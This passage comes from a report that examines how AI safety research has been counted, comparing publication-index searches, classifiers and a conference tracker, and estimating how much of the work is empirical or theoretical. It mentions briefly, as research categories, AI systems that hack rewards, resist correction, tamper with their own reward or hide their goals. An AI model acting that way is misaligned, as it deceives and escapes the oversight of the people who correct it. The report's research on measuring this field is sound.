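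Papers can also appear under several agendas. A safety argument based on debate is listed three times, once under "Theory". The reviewers also labelled many agendas by general approach, which is closer to method, with "maths/philosophy" as one option. But each label applies to a whole agenda, and tiling agents, which is among the most mathematical work in the field, is labelled "cognitivist science".

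Some entries contained mistakes. A commenter from AE Studio, a company with its own alignment research, pointed out that the three papers listed for its agenda had invented titles, though the links led to real work, and that a listed critique didn't seem to exist. A few wrong titles wouldn't change the totals much, but neither the reviewers nor the experts who checked drafts caught them. Arb Research also tried to group the papers automatically, much as Kirchner and colleagues had done, and found the result "wasn't very good".

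The 31% of items in alignment foundations up to 2022 and the 8% under "Theory" in 2025 were counted too differently to show that theory has shrunk to a quarter of its former share. Some decline is plausible, since research on language models has grown enormously. But the earlier count included nearly every forum post, however slight, while for the later one the reviewers kept roughly a quarter of the candidates and, by their own account, favoured work that was already easy to write up as a paper. Such a selection would tend to miss early-stage theory. The earlier count also included governance, which the later one excludes, and had too few recent preprints. Earlier editions of the review can't provide a comparable figure either, because the reviewers reorganised their categories in 2025 and regard them as specific to that year.

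## Counts from large publication indexes

Arb Research looked in places where safety researchers were known to publish. Another method starts from a general index of scholarship, such as Scopus or Web of Science, and picks out the safety papers with a search or a trained classifier. These indexes hold titles, abstracts, keywords and author affiliations from every discipline. They would probably include a paper by an engineer who tests whether a network for reading X-rays can handle noisy images, even if she has never heard of the Alignment Forum. Riedel and Deibel, who began with 17 organisations, would probably have missed that paper, and their rule about motive would have excluded it if they had found it.

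Large publication indexes give much higher totals. Riedel and Deibel listed 92 technical papers for 2019. *The state of global AI safety research* (2024), from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, put the total for 2017 to 2022 at about 30,000 articles, or 5,000 a year. These indexes don't cover forum posts, so they miss much of the theory that Kirchner and colleagues found on the Alignment Forum.

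### Searching for phrases

In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for documents published from 1985 to 2019. They wrote separate queries for topics such as AI ethics, adversarial robustness and value alignment, and adjusted them on Scopus until about 90% of sampled results were relevant. They did not measure recall, and they dropped topics such as verifiability because they couldn't get clean results.

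Some queries were much stricter than others. For adversarial robustness, a document only had to contain the phrase "adversarial examples". For value alignment, it needed either "value alignment" or "alignment problem", plus both "artificial" and "ethics". A technical paper on learning human preferences could easily lack the word "ethics". A paper on an interpretable model for credit scoring would match the interpretability query if it mentioned artificial intelligence. All but one of the queries also searched every field of the record, so a passing mention could be enough. The relative size of the topics therefore partly reflects the wording of the queries. Growth within a topic is safer to interpret, because the query is the same for every year.

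Juric and colleagues found a large increase in research from 2015. Interpretability, including work on explaining a model's decisions to its users, contributed most to the growth. AI ethics and adversarial robustness also grew strongly, as did value alignment from a much smaller base. There was almost nothing on AI policy until 2018. Reward hacking (an AI system getting its reward without doing what its designers wanted) and interruptibility (whether people can safely stop a system) attracted little work. Juric and colleagues suggest that some research on these two topics may be unpublished, like much of MIRI's work.

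Juric and colleagues give no overall total, but "machine learning" appears as a keyword 3,052 times, so the collection probably has at least 3,000 documents. Other common keywords include classification (2,089), decision trees (1,017) and fuzzy systems (929), and the journal with the most technical papers was *Expert Systems with Applications*. The collection looks more like applied machine learning in general than the work on Riedel and Deibel's list. Juric and colleagues did not read all the papers or sort them by method. They recommended "more concrete empirical work" without measuring how much of the literature was already empirical.

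Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025), in *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, used a much narrower search. They looked in Scopus for documents with "AI safety" or "safe AI" in the title, abstract or keywords, and ended up with 608 from 1995 to 20 June 2025.

| Year | Documents |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 |
| 2017 | 10 |
| 2018 | 19 |
| 2019 | 31 |
| 2020 | 38 |
| 2021 | 47 |
| 2022 | 45 |
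| 2023 | 86 |
| 2024 | 198 |
| 2025 (to 20 June) | 120 |

About 82% of the documents date from 2021 or later. Some of this growth may come from a change in vocabulary, since a researcher who called her work "robustness" in 2019 might call the same work "AI safety" in 2024. But the table may also understate the growth. Azmi and colleagues write that they selected "the 608 most cited publications", and it isn't clear whether the search found others. If it did, the selection would have excluded more new papers than old ones, because new papers have had less time to collect citations.

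The search also returned some papers that have little to do with AI safety. The 20 most cited documents include a review of methods for estimating the state of aircraft batteries and a system for generating realistic traffic scenarios. Another of the 20 is about explainable AI, but it may have matched only because its framework has the acronym SAFE-AI. But the search misses any paper on adversarial attacks or interpretability that doesn't use one of the two phrases.

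Azmi and colleagues conclude that about 67% of the papers are in computer science, engineering or mathematics, but this is a share of subject labels, and a document can have several. Computer science accounts for 40% of the labels but applies to 455 of the 608 documents (75%). The arts and humanities account for 7% of the labels and apply to 13% of the documents. Scopus also labels the journal or conference rather than the individual paper, so a philosophical essay in a computer science proceedings counts as computer science. The labels are therefore no better than topics for estimating how much of the work is empirical.

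### A trained classifier

The Observatory's classifier can identify safety papers that never use the phrase "AI safety". It runs on more than 280 million articles from arXiv, OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar and two other sources, so it covers many preprints as well as journal and conference papers. An article is counted only if it has an English title or abstract, one model labels it as relevant to AI, and another labels it as relevant to safety.

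To build the safety model, staff first defined AI safety broadly, as research that focuses on ensuring that AI systems do their intended job with few harmful side effects in real-world conditions. This includes robustness, explainability, bias and alignment with human values. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*, they then labelled 2,806 articles by hand, based on their titles and abstracts. They also wrote 83 rough rules, most based on keywords, publication venues or dates. They applied these rules to the labelled articles and 15,000 more, and software combined the results into a provisional label for each article. Finally, they trained a logistic regression model, the same type that Kirchner and colleagues used, on the provisional labels.

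The model had a precision of 73% and a recall of 80% on articles held back for testing. If those articles resemble AI research as a whole, then for every 100 articles the model selects, about 73 should be relevant, out of about 92 relevant articles in total. The model's count would then be only about 9% too high. But the staff drew some of the articles they labelled from conferences and workshops with a link to safety, so relevant papers were probably more common among them than in the full collection. If so, the model's precision on the full collection is below 73%, and the real number of safety papers could be much lower than its count.

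People also found the definition hard to apply. A second person independently labelled 256 of the articles and agreed with the first on 75% of them. If both had marked 30% of the articles as relevant, they would have agreed on 58% by chance, and Cohen's kappa would be about 0.40.

The definition also excludes a lot of theoretical work. Research agendas and normative arguments about what counts as fair or ethical do not normally qualify. A paper is less likely to qualify if its main contribution is to reframe a problem or pose questions for future research, and labellers are told to leave out papers whose relevance to AI is unclear. A proof that a trained network will tolerate small changes to its input could still count, because it is directly about how a system behaves in use. But much of agent foundations would probably fail, since the definition requires a direct link to the safe operation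 of AI systems in real-world conditions. The rules also work against some empirical papers, because those that mainly stress benchmark gains are less likely to qualify. Still, anyone who used this collection to measure the share of theoretical work would miss the theoretical work that the rules exclude.

### How many articles, and what share of AI research

The Emerging Technology Observatory now covers 2019 to 2024. It lists 11,829 articles with at least one author at a US organisation and puts the US share at 21%, which implies about 56,000 safety articles worldwide (55,000 to 58,000, allowing for rounding in the share). China comes next with 6,772 articles (12%), followed by Germany, the United Kingdom and India with roughly 2,300 to 2,600 each. Carnegie Mellon University has the most of any organisation, at 646. The Observatory's definition also takes in work from organisations well beyond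 those on Riedel and Deibel's list, such as the car-parts maker Robert Bosch, which is among the ten companies with the most articles.

In 2024 the Observatory estimated that safety made up about 2% of AI research, which the news site Semafor reported as a sign that there was more talk about safety than hard data. But the other 98% is very large and varied. In *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* (2026), the Observatory counts nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine from 2019 to 2024 and says they are roughly 10% of AI research in English. That implies about 2 million AI articles, so 56,000 safety articles would be just under 3%. Given the rounding, this isn't clearly different from the earlier 2%. Safety's share of the work by people who develop new AI systems could be quite different, because most of the 2 million articles may only apply existing methods to other subjects. Counts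 of papers at the main machine learning conferences are a closer measure of that share.

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of data on AI, also concludes that responsible AI is not keeping pace with what AI systems can do. Its summary cites a rise in documented AI incidents from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, and notes that few developers publish results on responsible-AI benchmarks. These findings are reasons for concern about how companies test and deploy AI, but they give little indication of how much research there is.

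The Observatory's counts are much larger than those from Azmi and colleagues' phrase search, but they grew at about the same rate. Safety articles increased by 315% from 2017 to 2022 in the Observatory's first report and by 312% from 2018 to 2023 in its next one. Over the same periods, the phrase search results increased by 350% and 353%, though from only 10 and 19 documents, so a few more or fewer would change these percentages a lot. The similar growth is some evidence that the increase up to 2023 didn't come only from more people adopting the phrase "AI safety".

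### Why the US share fell from 40% to 21%

The Observatory's first report put the US share of safety articles at 40%. *Still a drop in the bucket* (2025) put it at 30%, and it is now 21%. The number of US articles barely changed as their share fell.

| Years covered | Safety articles | US share | US articles | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 40% | about 12,000 | 12% |
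| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 30% | about 13,500 | 12% |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | 21% | 11,829 | 12% |

(The first two US totals and the last worldwide total are calculated from the other figures.)

Each edition drops the oldest year and adds a new one. For that change alone to raise the worldwide total from 30,000 to 45,000, 2023 would need about 15,000 more articles than 2017, and so account for at least a third of the six-year total. This is possible, because the Observatory saw an especially large increase in 2023. But its sources take time to add new publications, so the 2025 report probably also included articles from earlier years that were missing from the earlier report.

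The drop from about 13,500 US articles to 11,829 is harder to explain by changes in research. Annual US output rose by 66% between 2019 and 2024, so replacing 2018 with 2024 should have raised the total. The most likely reason is a change in the data. The Observatory rebuilt its system for matching authors to organisations and countries in 2025, and *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* says that corrected affiliations lowered some publication counts. The Observatory also dropped Web of Science as a source, which removed about 7% of its publications. It found that the loss was fairly even across regions, so the effect on the US share was probably small.

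Missing affiliations could also have lowered the share. The Observatory credits an article to a country if at least one author works there, so an article with authors in the United States and Japan counts once for each. An article with no affiliation data counts for no country but stays in the worldwide total. Suppose 30 of 100 articles have a US author, and an update adds 40 articles with no affiliations. The US share falls from 30% to 21%, even though the number of US articles hasn't changed. The Observatory doesn't say how many of its safety articles lack affiliations, so the size of the effect is unknown.

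Some of the decline is probably real. Within the current edition, which uses the same data and matching system for every year, the United States had the slowest growth of the ten countries with the most articles. The other nine all more than doubled their output, and China's rose by 365%. But the difference between 40% and 21% is not a valid measure of the decline. The figures may also undercount Chinese research, because the Observatory leaves out articles with neither a title nor an abstract in English.

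### A review that sorted papers by method

None of these counts separates empirical from theoretical papers. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) does, for a smaller set of mostly peer-reviewed papers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched Web of Science and Scopus on 1 November 2023 for papers that combined a term for AI or machine learning with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". The papers also had to contain at least one word from a list related to the design, deployment, operation or removal of an AI system, which included common words such as "model" and "data".

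This gave them 2,666 papers after they removed duplicates. That is surprisingly few for such common words, so they probably applied a further limit. They added 117 papers by following citations from 11 influential works, partly to catch important preprints. They then screened the titles and abstracts and read the remaining papers in full, rejecting any that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motivation, or applied only to a very specific domain. This left 383 papers, about one in seven.

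Like Riedel and Deibel, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh considered motive, but they looked for a motivation stated in the paper, which is easier to check than a guessed one. This criterion also includes work by people who care about safety for reasons unrelated to transformative AI, which suited the review's aim of showing that AI safety is much broader than preventing an existential catastrophe.

They sorted the papers by the type of risk they address. From most to least common, the types were:

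1. noise and outliers in the data
2. lack of monitoring, which includes work on interpretability
3. misspecified systems, such as those built to the wrong requirements
4. lack of control, including goals that conflict with human preferences
5. unsafe exploration by systems that learn through trial and error
6. adversarial attacks
7. conditions that change after training
8. undesirable behaviour, such as an agent resisting correction or tampering with its own reward

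The search terms partly explain this order. A search for "robust" will find many papers on noisy data, because "robust" is the usual word for a method that can handle noise. The least common type includes proofs about self-modifying agents and arguments about superintelligence, which often appear on forums that the review didn't cover. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they left out the Alignment Forum and most preprints. Their results are good evidence that a wide range of peer-reviewed work has a safety motivation, but weaker evidence about which risks get the most attention across the whole field.

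They classified a paper's method as applied if its conclusions came from empirical evidence, and as theoretical if its main conclusions came from proofs, philosophical argument, conceptual frameworks without empirical validation, or literature reviews. Including reviews makes their theoretical class broader than this report's, since a review of experiments has neither a proof nor a new argument at its core.

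The largest group of papers developed algorithms and tested them empirically, for example to make a classifier resistant to noise or to remove the influence of particular training data. The second largest group simulated agents, mostly with reinforcement learning, and the third developed frameworks for analysing AI systems, including benchmarks and datasets. The three most common kinds of work were therefore largely empirical. Theoretical papers mostly offered general frameworks and recommendations, while applied papers mostly developed and tested specific algorithms, which often lacked the guarantees a proof can provide.

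About 10% of the papers, or roughly 38, presented theoretical algorithms with proofs, often without any experiments. Arb Research listed a similar share of links, 8%, under "Theory", but it sorted them by topic. The 10% leaves out philosophical papers, conceptual frameworks and mathematical work on rational agents, which Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh put in other categories. The share of theoretical papers in their collection must therefore be higher than 10%, even without counting literature reviews.

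They admit that choosing keywords for each paper introduced some bias, but believe the effect was minimal because they had 383 papers. A large sample reduces random errors, but it doesn't help if the same person misjudges the same kind of paper every time. They could have gauged this bias better by having a second reader label a sample independently, as the Observatory did with its double-labelled articles.

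A similar study could now cover much more of the literature, because the Observatory publishes its safety labels for works in OpenAlex, a free index, and updates them monthly. Researchers could draw a random sample of labelled articles from each year, remove the false positives and record the method of the rest. Even a few hundred articles a year would give a rough trend in the empirical share, at least for the kinds of safety research that the Observatory's definition covers.

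## Safety papers at three machine learning conferences, 2019 to 2026

The AI Safety Research Tracker (2026) measures the share of safety papers at three of the main machine learning conferences: the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS).

The forum post *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* describes the tracker's results. The tracker's creators couldn't find a dataset that counted safety papers at these conferences, so they built one with a small grant from BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety. The dataset contains all 55,794 papers that ICLR and ICML accepted from 2019 to 2026 and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 to 2025.

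### How the tracker sorts papers

A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, sorts each paper into one of four classes by its title and abstract. The safety class covers work on "frontier & misalignment", meaning the most capable AI systems and those that pursue goals nobody intended. The other classes are truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities.

A paper on stopping a chatbot from inventing facts would normally go under truthfulness, while one on whether a chatbot lies to hide its goals would go under safety. The authors admit that the boundaries are fuzzy. Each paper gets only one class, so a borderline paper counts either in full or not at all.

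The model then assigns each safety paper to one of 17 subdomains and scores it on a seven-point scale for how centrally it addresses safety. The authors mention no minimum score, so their total of 2,328 safety papers seems to include those with the lowest scores. A cutoff could lower that total considerably. When Silva and Oduro dropped papers that treated safety as a side note, their number of candidates fell 31%, from 3,172 to 2,182.

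A high score doesn't mean that a paper is important. The authors wanted to rate each paper's relevance to existential risk, but found that language models do this badly and that even people can disagree. A paper on a narrow problem with only a vague link to serious risks can therefore count as much as any other.

### More papers and a larger share

| Year | Papers on safety | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
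|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

Safety papers made up 1.9% of the total from 2019 to 2024, the years the Observatory now covers. The Observatory's figure is just under 3%, but the tracker's definition is narrower because it puts most work on reliability and explanation in another class. The tracker's share has since risen well above both figures.

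The three conferences accepted 999 safety papers in 2026, 111 times as many as in 2019. The total number of accepted papers grew 4.4-fold over the same period, so safety's share grew 25-fold. If that share had stayed at its 2019 level, the conferences would have accepted about 40 safety papers in 2026.

The 25-fold figure is sensitive to mistakes because it starts from only nine papers. If the model missed three safety papers in 2019, the true increase is 19-fold, and if it wrongly included three, the increase is 38-fold. The share has grown about 5.5-fold since 2023. That figure is safer to use because there were 101 safety papers that year, so a few mistakes would hardly change it.

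The biggest jump came in 2024, when the number of accepted papers grew by 35% and the number of safety papers by 266%. Some of this may reflect a change in which kinds of models researchers studied rather than in how much they cared about safety. Silva and Oduro, who used nearly the same four classes, counted work on resisting adversarial inputs as reliability if it concerned a narrow image classifier and as safety if it concerned a language model. If the tracker uses the same rule, a researcher who switched from image classifiers to language models would have started producing "safety" papers without changing their research question.

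The number of safety papers rose from 744 in 2025 to 999 in 2026, but the 2026 figure covers only ICLR and ICML because NeurIPS doesn't take place until December. By Silva and Oduro's count, ICLR and ICML accepted 7,033 papers in 2025. According to the tracker, the three conferences have similar shares of safety papers, so roughly 430 of those papers were probably about safety. On that estimate, the number of safety papers at ICLR and ICML more than doubled in a year.

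But most of that growth came from the conferences getting bigger. The two conferences accepted 70% more papers in 2026 than in 2025, while the share about safety rose by a little over a third. If NeurIPS 2026 accepts as many papers as NeurIPS 2025 did and 8.3% of them are about safety, the total number of safety papers for 2026 will be about 1,440.

### How reliable the counts are

The tracker's list of accepted papers looks close to complete. Silva and Oduro collected papers from the same conferences separately and got the same totals for 2020, 2022 and 2023, and one paper fewer for 2024. The tracker has 298 more papers than they do for 2021 and 70 fewer for 2025, but neither gap matters much. If none of the 298 extra papers was about safety, removing them would raise the 2021 share of safety papers from 0.66% to 0.71%.

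We know less about how accurate the labels are. The write-up gives no precision, recall or kappa, and it lists no corrections. The authors adjusted the prompt until they thought the results were fair by their own criteria. They published the prompt, the code and the model's reasoning for every safety paper, so anyone can check whether any of the 2,328 don't belong.

The papers that the model missed are harder to find because they are scattered among the 53,466 it rejected. If just 1% of those are about safety, the model missed about 535 papers and its recall is at most 81%. A random sample of 500 rejected abstracts would then contain only five of them on average.

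Silva and Oduro's tests provide some indirect evidence. They used newer DeepSeek models and had a model from a different family repeat the first pass. The two models assigned the same class to 95% of papers, with a kappa of 0.85, so language models can apply definitions like these fairly consistently. The tracker's prompt may work better or worse than theirs, and labelling a few hundred papers by hand would settle the question.

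### What the safety papers are about

The subdomains are topics, and each safety paper has exactly one.

| Subdomain | What it covers | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | How models compute their outputs | 657 | 28.2% |
| Alignment training | Training models to behave as people want | 457 | 19.6% |
| Adversarial robustness | Resisting inputs designed to fool a model | 298 | 12.8% |
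| Red-teaming | Attacking a model to find its weaknesses | 286 | 12.3% |
| Safeguards | Filters and other barriers to harmful use | 199 | 8.5% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising systems that know more than their supervisors | 164 | 7.0% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Testing for abilities that could cause serious harm | 55 | 2.4% |
| Monitoring | Watching what a system does in use | 53 | 2.3% |
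| Multi-agent safety | Risks from AI systems that interact | 45 | 1.9% |
| Scheming and deception | Models that mislead people or hide their goals | 34 | 1.5% |
| Agent foundations | Mathematics and philosophy of idealised agents | 27 | 1.2% |
| Policy and governance | Rules and institutions for AI | 26 | 1.1% |
| Control | Constraining systems that may be misaligned | 9 | 0.4% |
| Strategy and forecasting | Predicting and planning for AI progress | 8 | 0.3% |
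| Model organisms | Models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study them | 5 | 0.2% |
| Biorisk | Help with making biological weapons | 3 | 0.1% |
| AI welfare | Whether AI systems have interests that matter morally | 2 | 0.1% |

The four largest subdomains account for 73% of the papers. These totals mostly describe recent research, since 91% of the safety papers date from 2024 or later. A topic that was prominent in 2020 but has since disappeared would barely affect them.

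In the paper's count, adversarial robustness was the largest subdomain from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Research on dangerous-capability evaluations, scheming and monitoring grew from almost nothing. The early ranking rests on only 105 safety papers over three years, so it could easily have been different if the model had classified some of them differently. Silva and Oduro, for example, found interpretability was already the largest topic in 2020.

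Adversarial robustness lost its lead even though the conferences accepted more papers on it per year. They accepted only 114 safety papers of any kind through 2022, so at least 184 of the 298 robustness papers date from 2023 or later. That is an average of at least 46 a year, compared with at most 35 a year from 2020 to 2022.

### Why agent foundations is a weak measure of theory

Agent foundations accounts for only 27 papers in eight years, about 1% of safety research at these conferences. Theory's share could be larger, because the tracker labels papers by topic rather than method. A proof about how well a training method can recover people's preferences, for example, would probably go under alignment training.

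A postdoctoral researcher at CHAI had the same difficulty when drawing up *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* and chose not to divide the field into theoretical and empirical work, noting that many of the topics include both.

Even if only a small share of the papers in the other subdomains are theoretical, they could outnumber those in agent foundations. If all 27 agent-foundations papers are theoretical, along with 5% of the remaining 2,301, there would be about 142 theoretical papers, or 6% of the total, and over four-fifths of them would be outside agent foundations. The 5% is an assumption, because the tracker has no data on the actual share.

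Agent foundations is also a poor measure of changes in the amount of theory. Silva and Oduro's figures work out to 6 agent-foundations papers in 2020 and about 8 in 2025. They write that agent foundations "almost disappeared" because the total number of safety papers grew from 34 to 1,282, which reduced its share from 17.6% to 0.6%.

### What accepted papers leave out

According to the tracker, its results are best read as a record of how safety has become part of wider AI research, not as a study of the whole safety field. It counts only accepted conference papers, and a lot of safety research appears elsewhere or never gets through review.

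NeurIPS received 21,575 submissions in 2025 and accepted 5,290, or about 25% (NeurIPS 2025). The overall acceptance rate at the three conferences stayed between 20% and 30%, but the rate for safety papers could have risen as reviewers became more favorable to the subject. Such a rise could explain only part of the growth. Even if reviewers had accepted 10% of safety submissions in 2019 and 40% in 2026, an extreme change, that alone would have raised safety's share only about fourfold.

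The count also leaves out workshops, which are smaller meetings at the same conferences where researchers often present early results. NeurIPS had 63 workshops in 2025, and NeurIPS (2026) has accepted 102 of 477 proposals for December. Most aren't about safety, but a new safety topic may well appear at a workshop some time before it reaches the main conference.

Even some fully reviewed papers are missing from the tracker. NeurIPS (2026) has a separate track for evaluations and datasets, and another that will present 88 papers from three journals. Silva and Oduro excluded datasets-and-benchmarks tracks. The tracker's totals nearly match theirs, so it probably leaves out most papers from those tracks too. This may be one reason it has so few papers on dangerous capabilities. Arb Research listed 183 entries on evaluations for 2025 alone, though its category is broader and some entries may appear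 more than once.

The conference tracker also omits work that appears only in preprints, company reports or forum posts. The maker of *The Guardrail*, a free website that uses a language model to sort new preprints every day, calls the volume of potentially relevant work "overwhelming". AI companies often publish safety tests in their own reports without submitting them to a conference. The conference tracker has almost no papers on control, model organisms and AI welfare, but because of these omissions, that is weak evidence that few people work on these subjects.

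Leaving out the Alignment Forum probably removes more theory than experiment, as Kirchner and colleagues' results suggest, while leaving out benchmark papers and company reports removes mostly empirical work. Nobody has measured both effects, so we can't assume that a conference count understates theory's share of the field, even if it misses a lot of theoretical work.

Preprints would be the easiest gap to fill, because the same model could process their titles and abstracts. The tracker's website has an experimental trend line for arXiv, but the authors draw no conclusions from it in their write-up. They list a proper extension to preprints as future work, possibly along with posts from LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

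## What methods and evidence safety papers use, 2020 to 2025

The conference tracker records each safety paper's topic but not how its authors support their claims. Silva and Oduro recorded both for papers from ten conferences. They argue that AI safety research neglects racial harm, especially harm to Black communities, and they wanted to know whether safety researchers use the kinds of evidence that have exposed such harm. Their figures also help show how much published safety research is empirical.

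The ten conferences include the tracker's three and AAAI, a general AI conference. These four supplied 76.5% of the 69,290 papers. Three conferences on language processing supplied 21.1%, and three on AI ethics and society supplied 2.5%.

### Two passes over the abstracts

The language model's first pass picked out 3,172 candidate safety papers and 5,202 candidate ethics papers. Only these went through a second pass, which used a prompt of about 4,100 words with worked examples of borderline cases. Running that prompt on every paper would have cost about five times as much.

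Silva and Oduro then dropped the 990 safety candidates in which the model judged safety to be a minor concern, which left 2,182 confirmed papers. The model could also flag a paper as belonging in another class, but Silva and Oduro didn't act on these flags. A paper misclassified as safety in the first pass therefore stayed in the count unless the model judged safety to be a minor concern in it.

The model also labelled each paper's methods and evidence:

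| Kind of label | Labels |
|---|---|
| Method | Benchmark or dataset; system evaluation; training intervention; inference intervention (a change to how a trained model runs); internal analysis; attack; formal theory; human study; conceptual or legal analysis; audit; review |
| Evidence | Automated metrics; judgement by a language model; human evaluation; participant study; deployed case; formal proof; argument only |

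A paper can have several method labels and several evidence labels. If researchers prove that a training method has some property and then test it on a language model, their paper should get the method labels for formal theory and training intervention, and the evidence labels for formal proof and automated metrics. In principle, these labels are enough to distinguish purely theoretical papers, purely empirical papers and papers that are both.

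### How far to trust the labels

Silva and Oduro had Gemma 4, a model from a different family, repeat both passes on samples of the papers. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper as a candidate for safety or ethics, with a kappa of 0.89. They agreed 85% of the time on whether to confirm a candidate, but kappa was only 0.46, partly because most candidates passed.

The study's own model confirmed 77% of the candidates. If Gemma had confirmed the same share, chance agreement would have been about 65% (0.77 × 0.77 + 0.23 × 0.23), and 85% agreement would have given a kappa of about 0.58. If each model had confirmed half of the candidates, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa would have been 0.70.

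A stronger imbalance can lower kappa much further. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) had three people classify 57 clinical trials by whether they randomised individuals or whole communities. Nearly all the trials randomised individuals. The classifiers agreed 84% of the time on average, yet kappa was 0.04, barely better than chance. Zec and colleagues recommend Gwet's AC1, whose estimate of chance agreement can't exceed 50%. For the same trials, AC1 was 0.88.

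AC1 for the confirmation step is 0.79. This is reassuring, but *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that AC1 values can't be compared with kappa values or read on the usual kappa scale, where 0.61 to 0.80 counts as substantial agreement.

The imbalance also doesn't explain the whole drop, since it would only lower kappa to 0.58. The reported figures are consistent only if Gemma confirmed about 90% of the candidates. In that case, it accepted nearly all the candidates that the study's model accepted and about two thirds of those that model rejected. So the models seem to have differed mainly in how strictly they classified candidates. A more lenient rule could have added hundreds of safety papers to the count.

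One of the two authors then checked cases where the models disagreed, making 131 judgements on 124 papers. On confirmation, the author agreed with the study's model in 29 of 34 cases, which suggests that its strictness was mostly right by the study's own definitions. On the first pass, the author agreed with Gemma in 18 of 30 cases. In all 18, the study's model had kept a paper that the author would have dropped, such as one that used "bias" in the statistical sense. The second pass can still remove such papers.

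The human check was limited, however. The authors had written the definitions, no second person judged the same papers, and Silva and Oduro don't make clear whether the author doing the check could see the models' labels. The check also left out every paper on which the models agreed, and two models can easily make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. Agreement between two models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two people who make mistakes independently.

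A more serious gap for comparing theory and experiment is that Silva and Oduro report no agreement figures for the method and evidence labels. They do report them for whether to keep and confirm a paper, for its topic group, and for questions about social and racial harm. The human check didn't cover the method and evidence labels either, so the shares below are untested.

### What the papers rely on

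Silva and Oduro give shares for seven of the 18 labels:

| Label | Kind | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | Evidence | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Model internals | Method | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks | Method | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Human studies | Method | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Participant data | Evidence | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Deployed systems | Evidence | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | Method | 0.4% | 4.9% |

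An automated metric is a score that software can calculate, such as the share of attacks that succeed against a chatbot. About 2,047 of the 2,182 safety papers are labeled as using one, so by this measure nearly all safety research at these conferences is empirical.

The next two method labels add little to the topic labels. About 820 papers analyse model internals, close to the 761 on interpretability. About 467 design attacks, close to the 422 on red-teaming.

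The last four labels are rare. About 24 safety papers study people, 17 draw on deployed systems and 9 audit a system. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, who read their papers in full, also found relatively little real-world testing of robots and other embodied systems.

Silva and Oduro conclude that evidence from people and institutions is nearly absent from safety research. This may be too strong, because they label human evaluation, in which people judge a model's output, separately and don't report what share of papers it covers. Some alignment training depends on human judgements, so this label could well apply to more papers than the 24 human studies. Abstracts may also omit that people rated the output.

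Safety and ethics papers probably use different evidence partly because they appear at different conferences. About 97% of the safety papers come from the machine learning and language conferences, where benchmark scores are the usual evidence for a claim. A third of the ethics papers come from the three ethics conferences, which are more open to interviews and audits. We don't have a breakdown of evidence by conference, so we can't tell how much safety and ethics papers at the same conferences differ.

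### How many papers could be purely theoretical

Silva and Oduro give no shares for formal theory, formal proof or argument only, the most useful labels for measuring theory. But their figure for automated metrics sets an upper limit on the share of papers that rest only on proof or argument. Such papers have no automated metrics, so if the labels are right, they make up at most the remaining 6.2%, or about 135 papers in six years. The true share is probably lower, because the 6.2% also includes any papers that relied on other measurements, such as a participant study or human ratings.

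The limit applies only to papers without experiments. A paper with both a theorem and a benchmark score is part of the 93.8%, and the published figures do not rule out that many of those papers contain proofs. In the earlier example of ten papers, the limit would apply to the two with only theorems but not to the three with both theorems and experiments. The share of papers with some theory could therefore be far above 6.2%.

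Even a fairly low error rate would change the limit. If the model wrongly gave the automated-metrics label to 5% of the papers that have it, those 102 papers would join the 135 without it, and the limit would rise to 10.9%.

Some theoretical papers may also have dropped out before the second pass. Silva and Oduro count learning theory as general machine learning, so a proof about how much data a model needs to learn people's preferences might not have counted as safety at all. (A broader definition of safety, such as Roytburg and Miller's, would change which papers count.)

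The 6.2% limit and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review can both be right, even though about 10% of the papers in the review presented algorithms with proofs and further papers were theoretical in other ways. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh classified a paper by where its main conclusions came from, so they could call a paper theoretical even if it included a small experiment. In the newer count, the same paper would fall under automated metrics. The review's search also ended in November 2023, whereas 85% of the papers in the newer count date from 2024 and 2025.

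Most of the papers date from 2024 and 2025, and only 320 are from 2020 to 2023, so the pooled figure of 93.8% can't show whether safety research has become more empirical. If 30% of the earlier papers had no automated metrics, the share without them in 2024 and 2025 would be about 2%, which would be a large shift away from theory. The pooled figure would be the same if the share without them had been 6.2% in every year, with no shift at all.

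Silva and Oduro plan to release their labels for every paper. Anyone could then calculate what share of each year's papers contain a formal proof and what share rely on argument alone. It would be worth checking a few hundred labels against the full papers first.

### Agent foundations: a falling share and a steady number

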